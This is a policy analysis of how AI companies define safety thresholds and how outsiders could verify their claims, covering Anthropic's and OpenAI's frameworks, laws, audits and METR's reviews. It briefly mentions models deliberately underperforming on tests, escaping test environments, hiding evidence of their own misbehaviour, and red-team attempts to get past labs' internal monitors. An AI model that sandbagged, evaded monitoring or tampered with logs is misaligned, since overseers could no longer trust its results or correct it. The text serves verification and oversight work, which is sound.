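The *International AI Safety Report*, written for policymakers by experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may impose measures that prove unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared. The 2025 edition describes two kinds of response. Rules can trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, or they can require developers to show evidence of safety before a release. Anthropic's first policy mostly relied on triggers. Its current recommendations to the industry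 are closer to requiring evidence of safety, but the company has not specified how much evidence is enough.

A company can state a decision rule even when its measurements are uncertain. In the uplift trial described earlier, the same unclear result would let a company continue under one rule and make it stop under another. A company that knows its tests are weak can choose the cautious rule, add a wide margin and set a date when the pass mark expires. Immature science would therefore make a pass mark rough, but it doesn't explain the lack of one.

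Karnofsky's own example suggests that a target could also improve the science. Anthropic's researchers prioritized better jailbreak filters largely because the policy required strong protection. A commitment to measure novice uplift to within 10 percentage points might similarly have led the company to fund a larger trial.

### Outdated tests and tests that become targets

Anthropic's revisions support the claim that precise criteria become outdated. The company redefined the automated research threshold twice within five months of issuing version 3.0. The benchmark saturation described earlier has also made several cyber tests useless for evaluating the strongest models.

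Precise criteria can also distort behaviour. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Karnofsky worries that employees who think a requirement is unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Capability thresholds give companies an incentive to score low, because crossing one is expensive. If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 48% with simple tools and 53% with better ones, a company could choose the simple tools and truthfully report that its model was below the threshold.

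Vague criteria leave that temptation in place. The same company could choose the weaker result and argue that its model gives no "significant" help. Outsiders would find that choice harder to detect than under a fixed method, which at least makes it visible.

Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. European regulators kept their numerical limits and added measurements on real roads, rather than asking for a strong argument that a car was clean. AI companies could likewise keep a threshold and change the test, using the kind of replacement rule suggested earlier, if someone independent chose the new test. Anthropic's board would then need to approve only the rule, since approving every new test would be impractical.

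The comparison is limited because regulators could directly measure the gases they wanted to reduce, whereas a score on virology questions is only a proxy for the danger of a biological attack. When a proxy stops working, a company may have to rethink the threshold as well as the test, as Anthropic did with automated research.

### Secrecy

A detailed list of the steps a model must master to help build a weapon could itself help someone build one, so Anthropic has good reason to keep its list private.

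Anthropic gives four grounds for redacting a Risk Report: public safety, legal obligations, intellectual property and personal privacy. Redacting to protect intellectual property is legitimate, but it benefits the company more than the public, so readers need to know which ground applies. Anthropic now aims to briefly justify each redaction, though it warns that many justifications will be very general.

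Companies also need to keep only part of a criterion secret. The questions in a weapons test may need to stay private, but the number of participants, the pass mark, the statistical rule and the consequence rarely do. For its virology trial, Anthropic published the 2-times mark and the limit on critical failures, but not the task. If a company fears that even the pass mark would reveal too much, it can deposit the full criterion with a government institute before testing, and the institute could later confirm that the company had not changed it.

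### Competition and clauses about rivals

Companies cite competition as a reason to limit their promises. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It calls this a collective action problem, in which each company would accept a restriction if the others did but loses by accepting it alone. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI also says international standards could solve collective action problems and create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

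Both companies wrote this concern into their frameworks before 2026. Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival created a serious risk by passing a threshold, or coming close to passing it, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

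OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause. The Decoder reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk does not rise. OpenAI also committed to announcing any such change and keeping its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

These clauses depend on marginal risk, the amount that one company adds to an existing danger. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and ten attackers a year could each cause a disaster with any model that lacks safeguards. If company C removes its safeguards, all ten attackers can use its model, so companies A and B can then remove theirs without adding any attacks. A and B can each truthfully say that their marginal risk is zero, although the public still faces ten attacks a year.

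The companies would then find it hard to restore their safeguards. If C restored its own, the attackers would switch to A or B, so C could argue that acting alone would achieve nothing. Standards can fall this way without any company breaking its promise. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's slows the fall but doesn't prevent it. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of misuse and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 60% and still meet that condition. The requirement that overall risk not rise gives more protection, but it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of what attackers would do.

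In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its automated research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a convincing case that it has contained the risk. Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close to having such a model and can't make that case. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

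If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that this adds little marginal risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report. These conditions are useful because a reader can see when the company relies on the argument and who accepted it.

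Vague standards also make competition worse. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and a company that wants to relax its safeguards can always suspect that others already have. If every developer published results from the same safeguard test, each could check whether its rivals had kept up, and a promise to match them could be verified.

Competition explains why companies make promises conditional, but a conditional promise can still be exact. For example, a company could promise to block at least 95% of a fixed set of attacks unless a named rival's equally capable model blocked less than 80%. Companies may avoid such wording because they can reinterpret a vague promise when it becomes hard to keep, though this is an inference about their motives. Karnofsky gives a more favourable explanation. He thinks nobody can yet write a rigid commitment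 that will still be sensible after the technology and politics change.

He also doubts that any leading company would pause or significantly slow development on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's conduct since then is a partial counterexample. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of another kind on hold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. These delays followed a serious incident and were fairly short, so they don't show that a company would accept a long delay while a rival caught up.

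### Opposite legal incentives

Europe and California give companies opposite incentives on how precise to be. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to define risk tiers for each systemic risk, the Code's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The tiers must be "measurable", depend at least partly on a model's capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A signatory may use other criteria only if tiers are unsuitable, and not for the four risks the Code singles out: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

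Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code itself sets no numerical tiers, so its effect on the precision of companies' criteria depends on how strictly the European Commission interprets "measurable".

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds, but it doesn't require those thresholds to be measurable. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. A company that promised to stop 95% of attacks and stopped 93% would have broken a clear commitment, while one that promised "robust" safeguards could argue that the same result complied. The law protects developers whose mistaken statements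 about risk were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no matching exception for those who honestly try to meet a precise target and miss.

Suppose one company makes a precise promise and another makes a vague one, and each has a 20% chance of missing its standard in a given year. The attorney general has a 90% chance of proving a breach of the precise promise and a 10% chance of proving a breach of the vague one. With these invented figures, and the maximum fine for one violation, the first company should expect to pay $180,000 a year and the second $20,000. The first amount is nine times larger, but both are trivial for a company worth billions. Bad publicity from a proven breach would probably matter more.

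A company can also change its framework before violating it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes precise commitments less risky. It also lets the company relax a target it expects to miss.

Legal exposure seems an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's early changes, because the company abandoned fixed tests in October 2024, a few weeks after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill and almost a year before he signed SB 53. The law could still have influenced version 3.0, but neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky gives it as a reason. Anthropic mentions the law mainly as a success, because it made frameworks like its own compulsory.

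Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal duties in documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, partly because OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to develop the science and to go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 that it covers both California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI therefore faces opposing incentives in writing it, because a measurable tier written to satisfy the EU Code could become a clear commitment for California's attorney general to enforce.

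Separating voluntary policies from legally enforceable documents could make the voluntary policies more ambitious, because a company may face less legal risk if it misses a target in them. It could also let a company keep its ambitious language out of the enforceable documents and include only its minimum duties there. The use of separate documents shows that companies pay attention to legal definitions, but it doesn't show that they choose vague wording to avoid fines.

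### OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios, the company said models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds imagined in a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI said the wider changes to its safety practices were a general tightening of standards, not just a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

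OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. AI Lab Watch's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't state how much assurance OpenAI required, so the framework wasn't "much of a commitment".

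The April 2025 version appears to be the latest one published. OpenAI used it to classify Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, two weeks after announcing the rewrite. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because it could have finished a new framework first and raised the threshold so that Astra didn't meet it. Anthropic made a similar change in May 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing the first model that required it.

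OpenAI's November account of its process suggests that its new framework may rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. The company has introduced these and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. OpenAI says it evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient" at each stage. Like Anthropic's move from fixed levels to arguments, this leaves unclear how strong an argument must be. The new framework could still be more measurable than the old one, because a safety case can contain numerical pass marks.

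### Evidence and conjecture about motives

Immature science doesn't fully explain why companies keep most criteria qualitative, because companies are not most precise about the risks they can measure best. Cyberattacks have the best data and the most realistic tests, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Automated research is much harder to connect to any harm, yet both Anthropic and OpenAI define it with a number. Immature science also can't explain why companies leave out figures they could choose themselves, such as the hours an outside team will spend attacking a safeguard.

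The best-supported explanation is that tests become outdated, which anyone can check in the published versions and benchmark scores. Companies have a sound case for keeping test questions secret, but a weak one for keeping pass marks secret. Competition is a well-documented reason for dropping the promise to pause, because Anthropic gives it. The claims that companies choose vague words to keep their options open or to avoid penalties are still conjecture. They fit the companies' incentives, but no published document or insider statement confirms them.

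The companies' own explanations also deserve some caution, since any company would rather say that the science is difficult than that qualitative criteria are commercially convenient. Karnofsky's account is more credible than most because some of it is unflattering to his employer, Anthropic. He admits that staff felt pressure to find models safe, and that the company let people believe it had made a firmer promise than it had.

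One way to test these explanations is to examine the documents that companies write for European regulators. If those documents contain measurable tiers for biological weapons or cyberattacks that the voluntary policies lack, then neither immature science nor secrecy can explain the omission. If the tiers are just as vague despite the threat of much larger fines, the companies' claim that nobody yet knows how to write better ones is more plausible, unless regulators have not insisted on better ones.

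## Evidence that would let outsiders check a claim

A company might announce that its new model does not cross the company's cyber threshold, because the model failed all 60 of its attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network. A sceptical reader might wonder whether the company ran the test as described, whether it left out successful attempts, whether it brought out the model's full abilities, and whether customers will receive the version it tested. The reader might also doubt that results on this test reveal much about real attacks. Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence that would settle some of these doubts. They range from a fuller test report, which requires the least effort, to placing outside researchers in the company's offices with access to its internal systems, which requires the most.

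### Reporting standards

A reporting standard lists what a developer should publish about each test, so that readers can see what is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes one for chemical and biological tests, because outsiders often couldn't judge from a system card how good a test was. It sets out 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of reporting that would meet them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three system cards from the spring of 2025 with these criteria. It notes that several developers already share many details with government institutes, and argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

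The first version of STREAM doesn't cover cyber tests, but a similar list for them would make the 60 failures much more informative. The company would state how many tokens each attempt could use, which software the model worked through, whether it still refused dangerous requests, and how far the best attempt got. Reporting 60 failures in 60 attempts, rather than just saying that the model failed the cyber evaluation, lets a reader calculate that a success rate above about 5% is unlikely. A good standard would also have required AISI to explain why its count for GPT-5.5 rose from 2 to 3.

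A complete report can still be false, though, and an honest, detailed one can describe a poor test. Readers also cannot tell whether the company left out 200 other attempts.

### Registering the test in advance

Medical journals once had the same problem with drug trials, because a company could run several and publish only the ones that went well. Since 2005, leading journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Anterola and colleagues want a similar rule for their cyber trigger, with the developer handing over a dated plan that anyone can compare with the published result.

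Without a plan, a company can choose which results to report. Suppose a model completes the attack 10% of the time and the company runs four batches of ten attempts. Each batch has a 35% chance of containing no successes (0.9^10), so the chance that at least one batch contains none is about 82% (1 − 0.65^4). The company could publish only that batch and truthfully report no successes in ten attempts.

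A company can register a plan without revealing it. It runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, but changing even a comma in the file would produce a different string. When the company later releases the plan or shows it to an auditor, the file can be hashed again to check that the strings match. If the pass mark were the only unknown part, an outsider could find it by hashing the plan with every possible mark, so the company should add long random text to the file before hashing it.

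Registration doesn't stop a company from testing the model informally, seeing where it scores and then registering a pass mark just above that score. To rule this out, the company would have to register the mark before it had a model to test, or let someone inspect its computing records. Registration also doesn't stop the company from setting the mark far too high.

### Proof from the hardware

A registered plan doesn't prove that the company followed it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that encrypt their memory so that even the owner of the machine can't look inside. The developer loads the model's weights, and the auditor loads the test code and questions. The hardware runs the test and produces a signed record, which goes into a public registry. In simplified form, the record contains

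hash(weights), hash(test code), hash(questions), score

and a signature made with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can use the manufacturer's public key to check the signature. The auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions, so this method avoids much of the conflict between secrecy and verification. If the company had registered its test code in advance, the two hashes would also show that it ran the code it had promised to run.

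The record proves that particular weights got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test was good or that the developer loaded its strongest version of the model. To link the score to the product, customers must also verify that the model answering them has the same hash. The proof also depends on the chip's security, and researchers have broken into several generations of such hardware.

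The prototype ran ordinary benchmarks on Llama-3.1, a model whose weights anyone can download. A simulated network attack would be harder to run inside the protected environment, because the model has to send commands to about 20 other computers. Either the whole network would have to run inside that environment, or the auditor would have to trust the part outside it.

### Repeating the test

An outside body with access to the model can run the test itself. Governments have done this since 2024, when the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic had agreed to the test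 voluntarily, and the institutes published the results about four weeks after the model's release. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it had redesigned part of its safeguards because government testers had found a universal jailbreak.

Repeating a test a few times can refute a claim but does little to confirm it. If an outside team saw two successes in ten attempts, the company's 60 failures would look doubtful. If both teams had tested the same model in the same way, the chance that both successes would fall in the outside team's ten attempts is only about 2%. But if the outside team saw ten failures instead, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would fall only from 4.9% to 4.2%.

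An outside team may also fail because it lacked access, information or time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often receive limited amounts of all three. Because the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it, they propose a common way to describe what an evaluator received. Such a description would be useful because the three limits have different effects. A team with only two days may never get its software working properly, and a team with months but no information may not know that the company gave it a weaker version of the model.

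Information from the developer can also reveal whether a result is misleading. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and its training. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the measured capabilities. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. An evaluator who saw only the model's final answers would have had much less reason to believe that.

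### Safety cases

Tests cover only part of what a company has to show before a release. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to release. The developer gives it to a reviewer, who looks for steps that don't follow. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

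A case for the cyber claim might rest on four statements: the model can't complete the simulated attack, the testers got close to its best performance, real networks are at least as hard to attack as the simulated one, and the model offers attackers no other serious help. If the company is 95% sure of each and they are independent, it can be only 81% sure that all four are true (0.95^4). If they aren't independent, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. Writing the statements down lets a reviewer see this combined doubt and decide which statement to challenge. Here it would probably be the last, since a model could fail the simulation and still be very good at finding software flaws.

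In September 2026 OpenAI called for requiring developers to produce safety cases for training runs. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the idea, because the model involved did its damage before any release. But a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the safety case would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models, the strength of the containment, and a promise to pause and test at set points during the run. Since OpenAI had underestimated what its own model could do, the promise to pause deserves more weight than the forecasts.

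The main danger with a safety case is that the people who write it want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case is therefore much stronger evidence when someone independent has tried to find flaws in it.

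### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it introduced when it rewrote its policy, are close to safety cases, and METR has reviewed several of them or their predecessors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. For its review of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. That review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found most of the evidence clearly presented but identified some places where more analysis would help.

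METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of the February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Most of Anthropic's tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who estimated how likely the model was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". The survey therefore could not distinguish employees who thought this was 45% likely from those who thought it was impossible.

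Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then asked those five, but not the others, to clarify what they meant. It later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. A plan registered in advance could have prevented this selective follow-up by requiring Anthropic to contact all the participants or none.

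METR also objected to the logic, arguing that ruling out full automation wasn't enough because AI that did all the engineering and experiments could speed up progress enormously, even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR still agreed the risk was very low, but for reasons Anthropic hadn't relied on. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a major field of research. A simple pass or fail verdict would not have shown that the claim was probably true but the published evidence for it was inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and METR published a second version of its review that took the correction into account.

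The process also had weaknesses. METR published its review on 8 May, nine weeks after starting on 6 March, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. However, Anthropic requested no redactions, and it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

Anthropic's current policy improves on this. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days and restricts what they publish only to protect confidential information. Reviewers must assess the reasoning, say whether the report contains enough information, and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. But Anthropic has to obtain a review only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed its automated research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so whether outsiders must check the company's estimate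 depends on that estimate. Its oversight trust can also request a review. In mid-August, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the latest report. METR later reviewed two sections of the report.

### Researchers inside the company

A reviewer who works from documents mostly sees what the company chose to write down. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The researchers have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

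Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator at this level, the highest. Evaluators at the middle level will see less but can also publish without approval. At the lowest level, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

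These terms followed hard negotiation. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and the prompt publication of assessments.

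Outsiders with inside access can run tests that no document review could replace. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. In October another METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Neither company publishes the share of violations its monitors miss, and exercises like these are a first step towards measuring it.

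Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. His employer sells security services, but his objection is sound. A bigger difference is that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

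The public also has to take much of METR's judgement on trust, as with its heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research pace. Readers had more basis for judging an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They can't see what the companies redacted, but METR has seen it, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of it was important to the report's conclusions.

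Secrets can also leak from any evaluator with deep access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" could mean that a reviewer spent two days with a company's documents or eleven weeks in its offices. Financial auditors distinguish limited assurance, where the auditor reports only that they found nothing wrong, from reasonable assurance, where the auditor has done enough work to give a positive opinion.

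Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits of AI companies. The institute's *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest covers audits of a system over a limited period, and the highest requires continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The audits would cover the whole organisation as well as individual models, and continue as risks change.

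For the cyber claim, an auditor at the lowest level might read the logs of the 60 attempts that the company provided. An auditor at a higher level would also search the company's computing records for attempts it hadn't mentioned, interview the staff who ran them, and repeat some of the attempts without warning. The level describes how much confidence the audit deserves, not how safe the model is, so a high-level audit could show with high confidence that a model is dangerous.

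The highest level has mostly not been reached. A company that wanted to hide a successful attack could run it on rented computers that the auditor didn't know about, and few people have both the technical skill to catch this and independence from the industry.

### Incident reports as a check on forecasts

A forecast about a catastrophe is almost impossible to check, but companies also make claims about smaller, more frequent failures. Suppose a company estimates a 5% chance per quarter that a model will escape its test environment. If escapes occur in three of the next eight quarters, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of 5% would produce three or more such quarters only about 0.6% of the time. The same people probably made the company's other estimates, so readers would have reason to doubt those too.

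*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post, describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguard classifiers and retroactively revised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers could not have found the gap by reading the company's earlier report, because Anthropic hadn't noticed it yet. They might have found it by sending harmful test requests through the real system.

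Incident counts can mislead because a company can report only what it detects. If ten violations occur each quarter and better monitoring raises the share detected from 30% to 90%, the number of reports rises from three to nine although the danger has not increased. A report of zero incidents means little without a tested detection rate. METR has also warned that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so the logs behind an incident report need protection from tampering by the model as well as by people.

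### Checking the cyber claim part by part

No one kind of evidence would settle the claim about the 60 failed attempts, but most of its parts have a suitable check.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that could settle it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| The company chose the test and pass mark beforehand | Registered plan | Anyone |
| This model failed all 60 attempts | Hardware attestation, or complete logs | Anyone with the signed record, or an auditor |
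| The company left out no successes | Computing records and staff interviews | Auditor or embedded evaluator |
| The model was doing its best | Repeated tests without refusals, and a review of its reasoning | Skilled evaluator with deep access |
| Customers get the same model | Matching hashes, or release records | Customers or an auditor |
| Failing the test means being below the threshold | Safety case, with harder tests and tests for finding flaws | Independent cyber experts |

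What the test in the last row can show depends on how the company words its threshold. If the threshold is one completed attack, the test shows directly whether the model has reached it, but if it is the ability to attack "reasonably hardened targets", experts can only judge whether the evidence is convincing. A model's failure on a weakly defended network is fairly good evidence that it can't take over a well-defended one, but weaker evidence about its skill at finding software flaws.

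A company has much more to prove if it admits that its model crosses the threshold but claims that its safeguards make the release acceptable. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to examine, including how often the wrong people pass identity checks, how often attackers evade monitoring, how easily they can take over a legitimate customer's account, and whether they can buy access through someone else. Testing the model doesn't measure any of this. They consider their proposed trigger partly verifiable now through standardised tests, but not enforceable, because no oversight body can compel such audits across companies and penalise those that fail.

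### What the law would add

Audits under Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, begin in 2028, and California has planned a registry of AI auditors. The public could use the registry to see who is doing the audits, but it wouldn't by itself make them thorough.

Congress has several competing proposals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that combined independent verification organisations with a three-year limit on state rules. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. In October, MeriTalk reported on a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Politico reported on the bill that Anthropic had drafted.

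| Proposal | Who checks | When | After finding an urgent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Organisations that the government licenses | Continuously | Evaluator refers it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Periodically | Evaluator reports it within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
| Cantwell framework | Government and independent experts | Continuous testing, and an audit before release | Developers disclose material risks and report incidents |

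A licence is a stronger requirement than registration if the government can refuse it to evaluators who lack skill or independence. According to the office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the lawmakers behind the FRONTIER Act, evaluators under the Act could see unredacted records at any time. METR does not have this legal right at Anthropic.

Under the reported wording of Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours would start only when an assessment was finished, even if the evaluator found a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment. The Commerce Department could then stop the model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

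Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would also override state rules on third-party audits, public risk disclosures and incident reports. The draft could therefore cancel the Illinois audits before they begin. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an alert from the law firm Baker Botts, stresses that this is an early, private draft. Anthropic based it on a policy framework that would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

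Only the Cantwell framework explicitly requires an audit before release. An audit at that stage can change the release decision, but it also puts the auditor under pressure whenever a company is in a hurry to launch. Continuous access would reduce this pressure, because an evaluator who had followed the model through training would have less to examine at the end.

### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This rules out the most direct bribes, but an evaluator that wants repeat business still has a reason to please the developer. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects four more years of work. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, it would cost the evaluator $8 million in expected fees, even though no payment depended on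 the result.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment in which half of the factories, chosen at random, were assigned an auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Auditing AI safeguards involves more judgement than measuring pollution, so the temptation to be lenient is probably greater.

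METR avoids the problem of fees by not accepting payment for this work. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need the companies' money. But METR can't do most of its work without model access, and its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. SecureBio is in a weaker position. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

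Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and excludes teams whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The oversight trust must also approve each reviewer. These are good rules, but Anthropic still picks the candidates. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether evaluators remain independent.

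Bank supervision offers a more complete solution. The main US regulator of national banks charges the banks for its costs but decides whom to send and what to examine. A similar levy on AI developers could pay for evaluators whom a government body assigned for a fixed term, so evaluators would not risk losing their next contract by writing a harsh report. The government would first need to find enough qualified people, many of whom now work for the companies they would have to examine.
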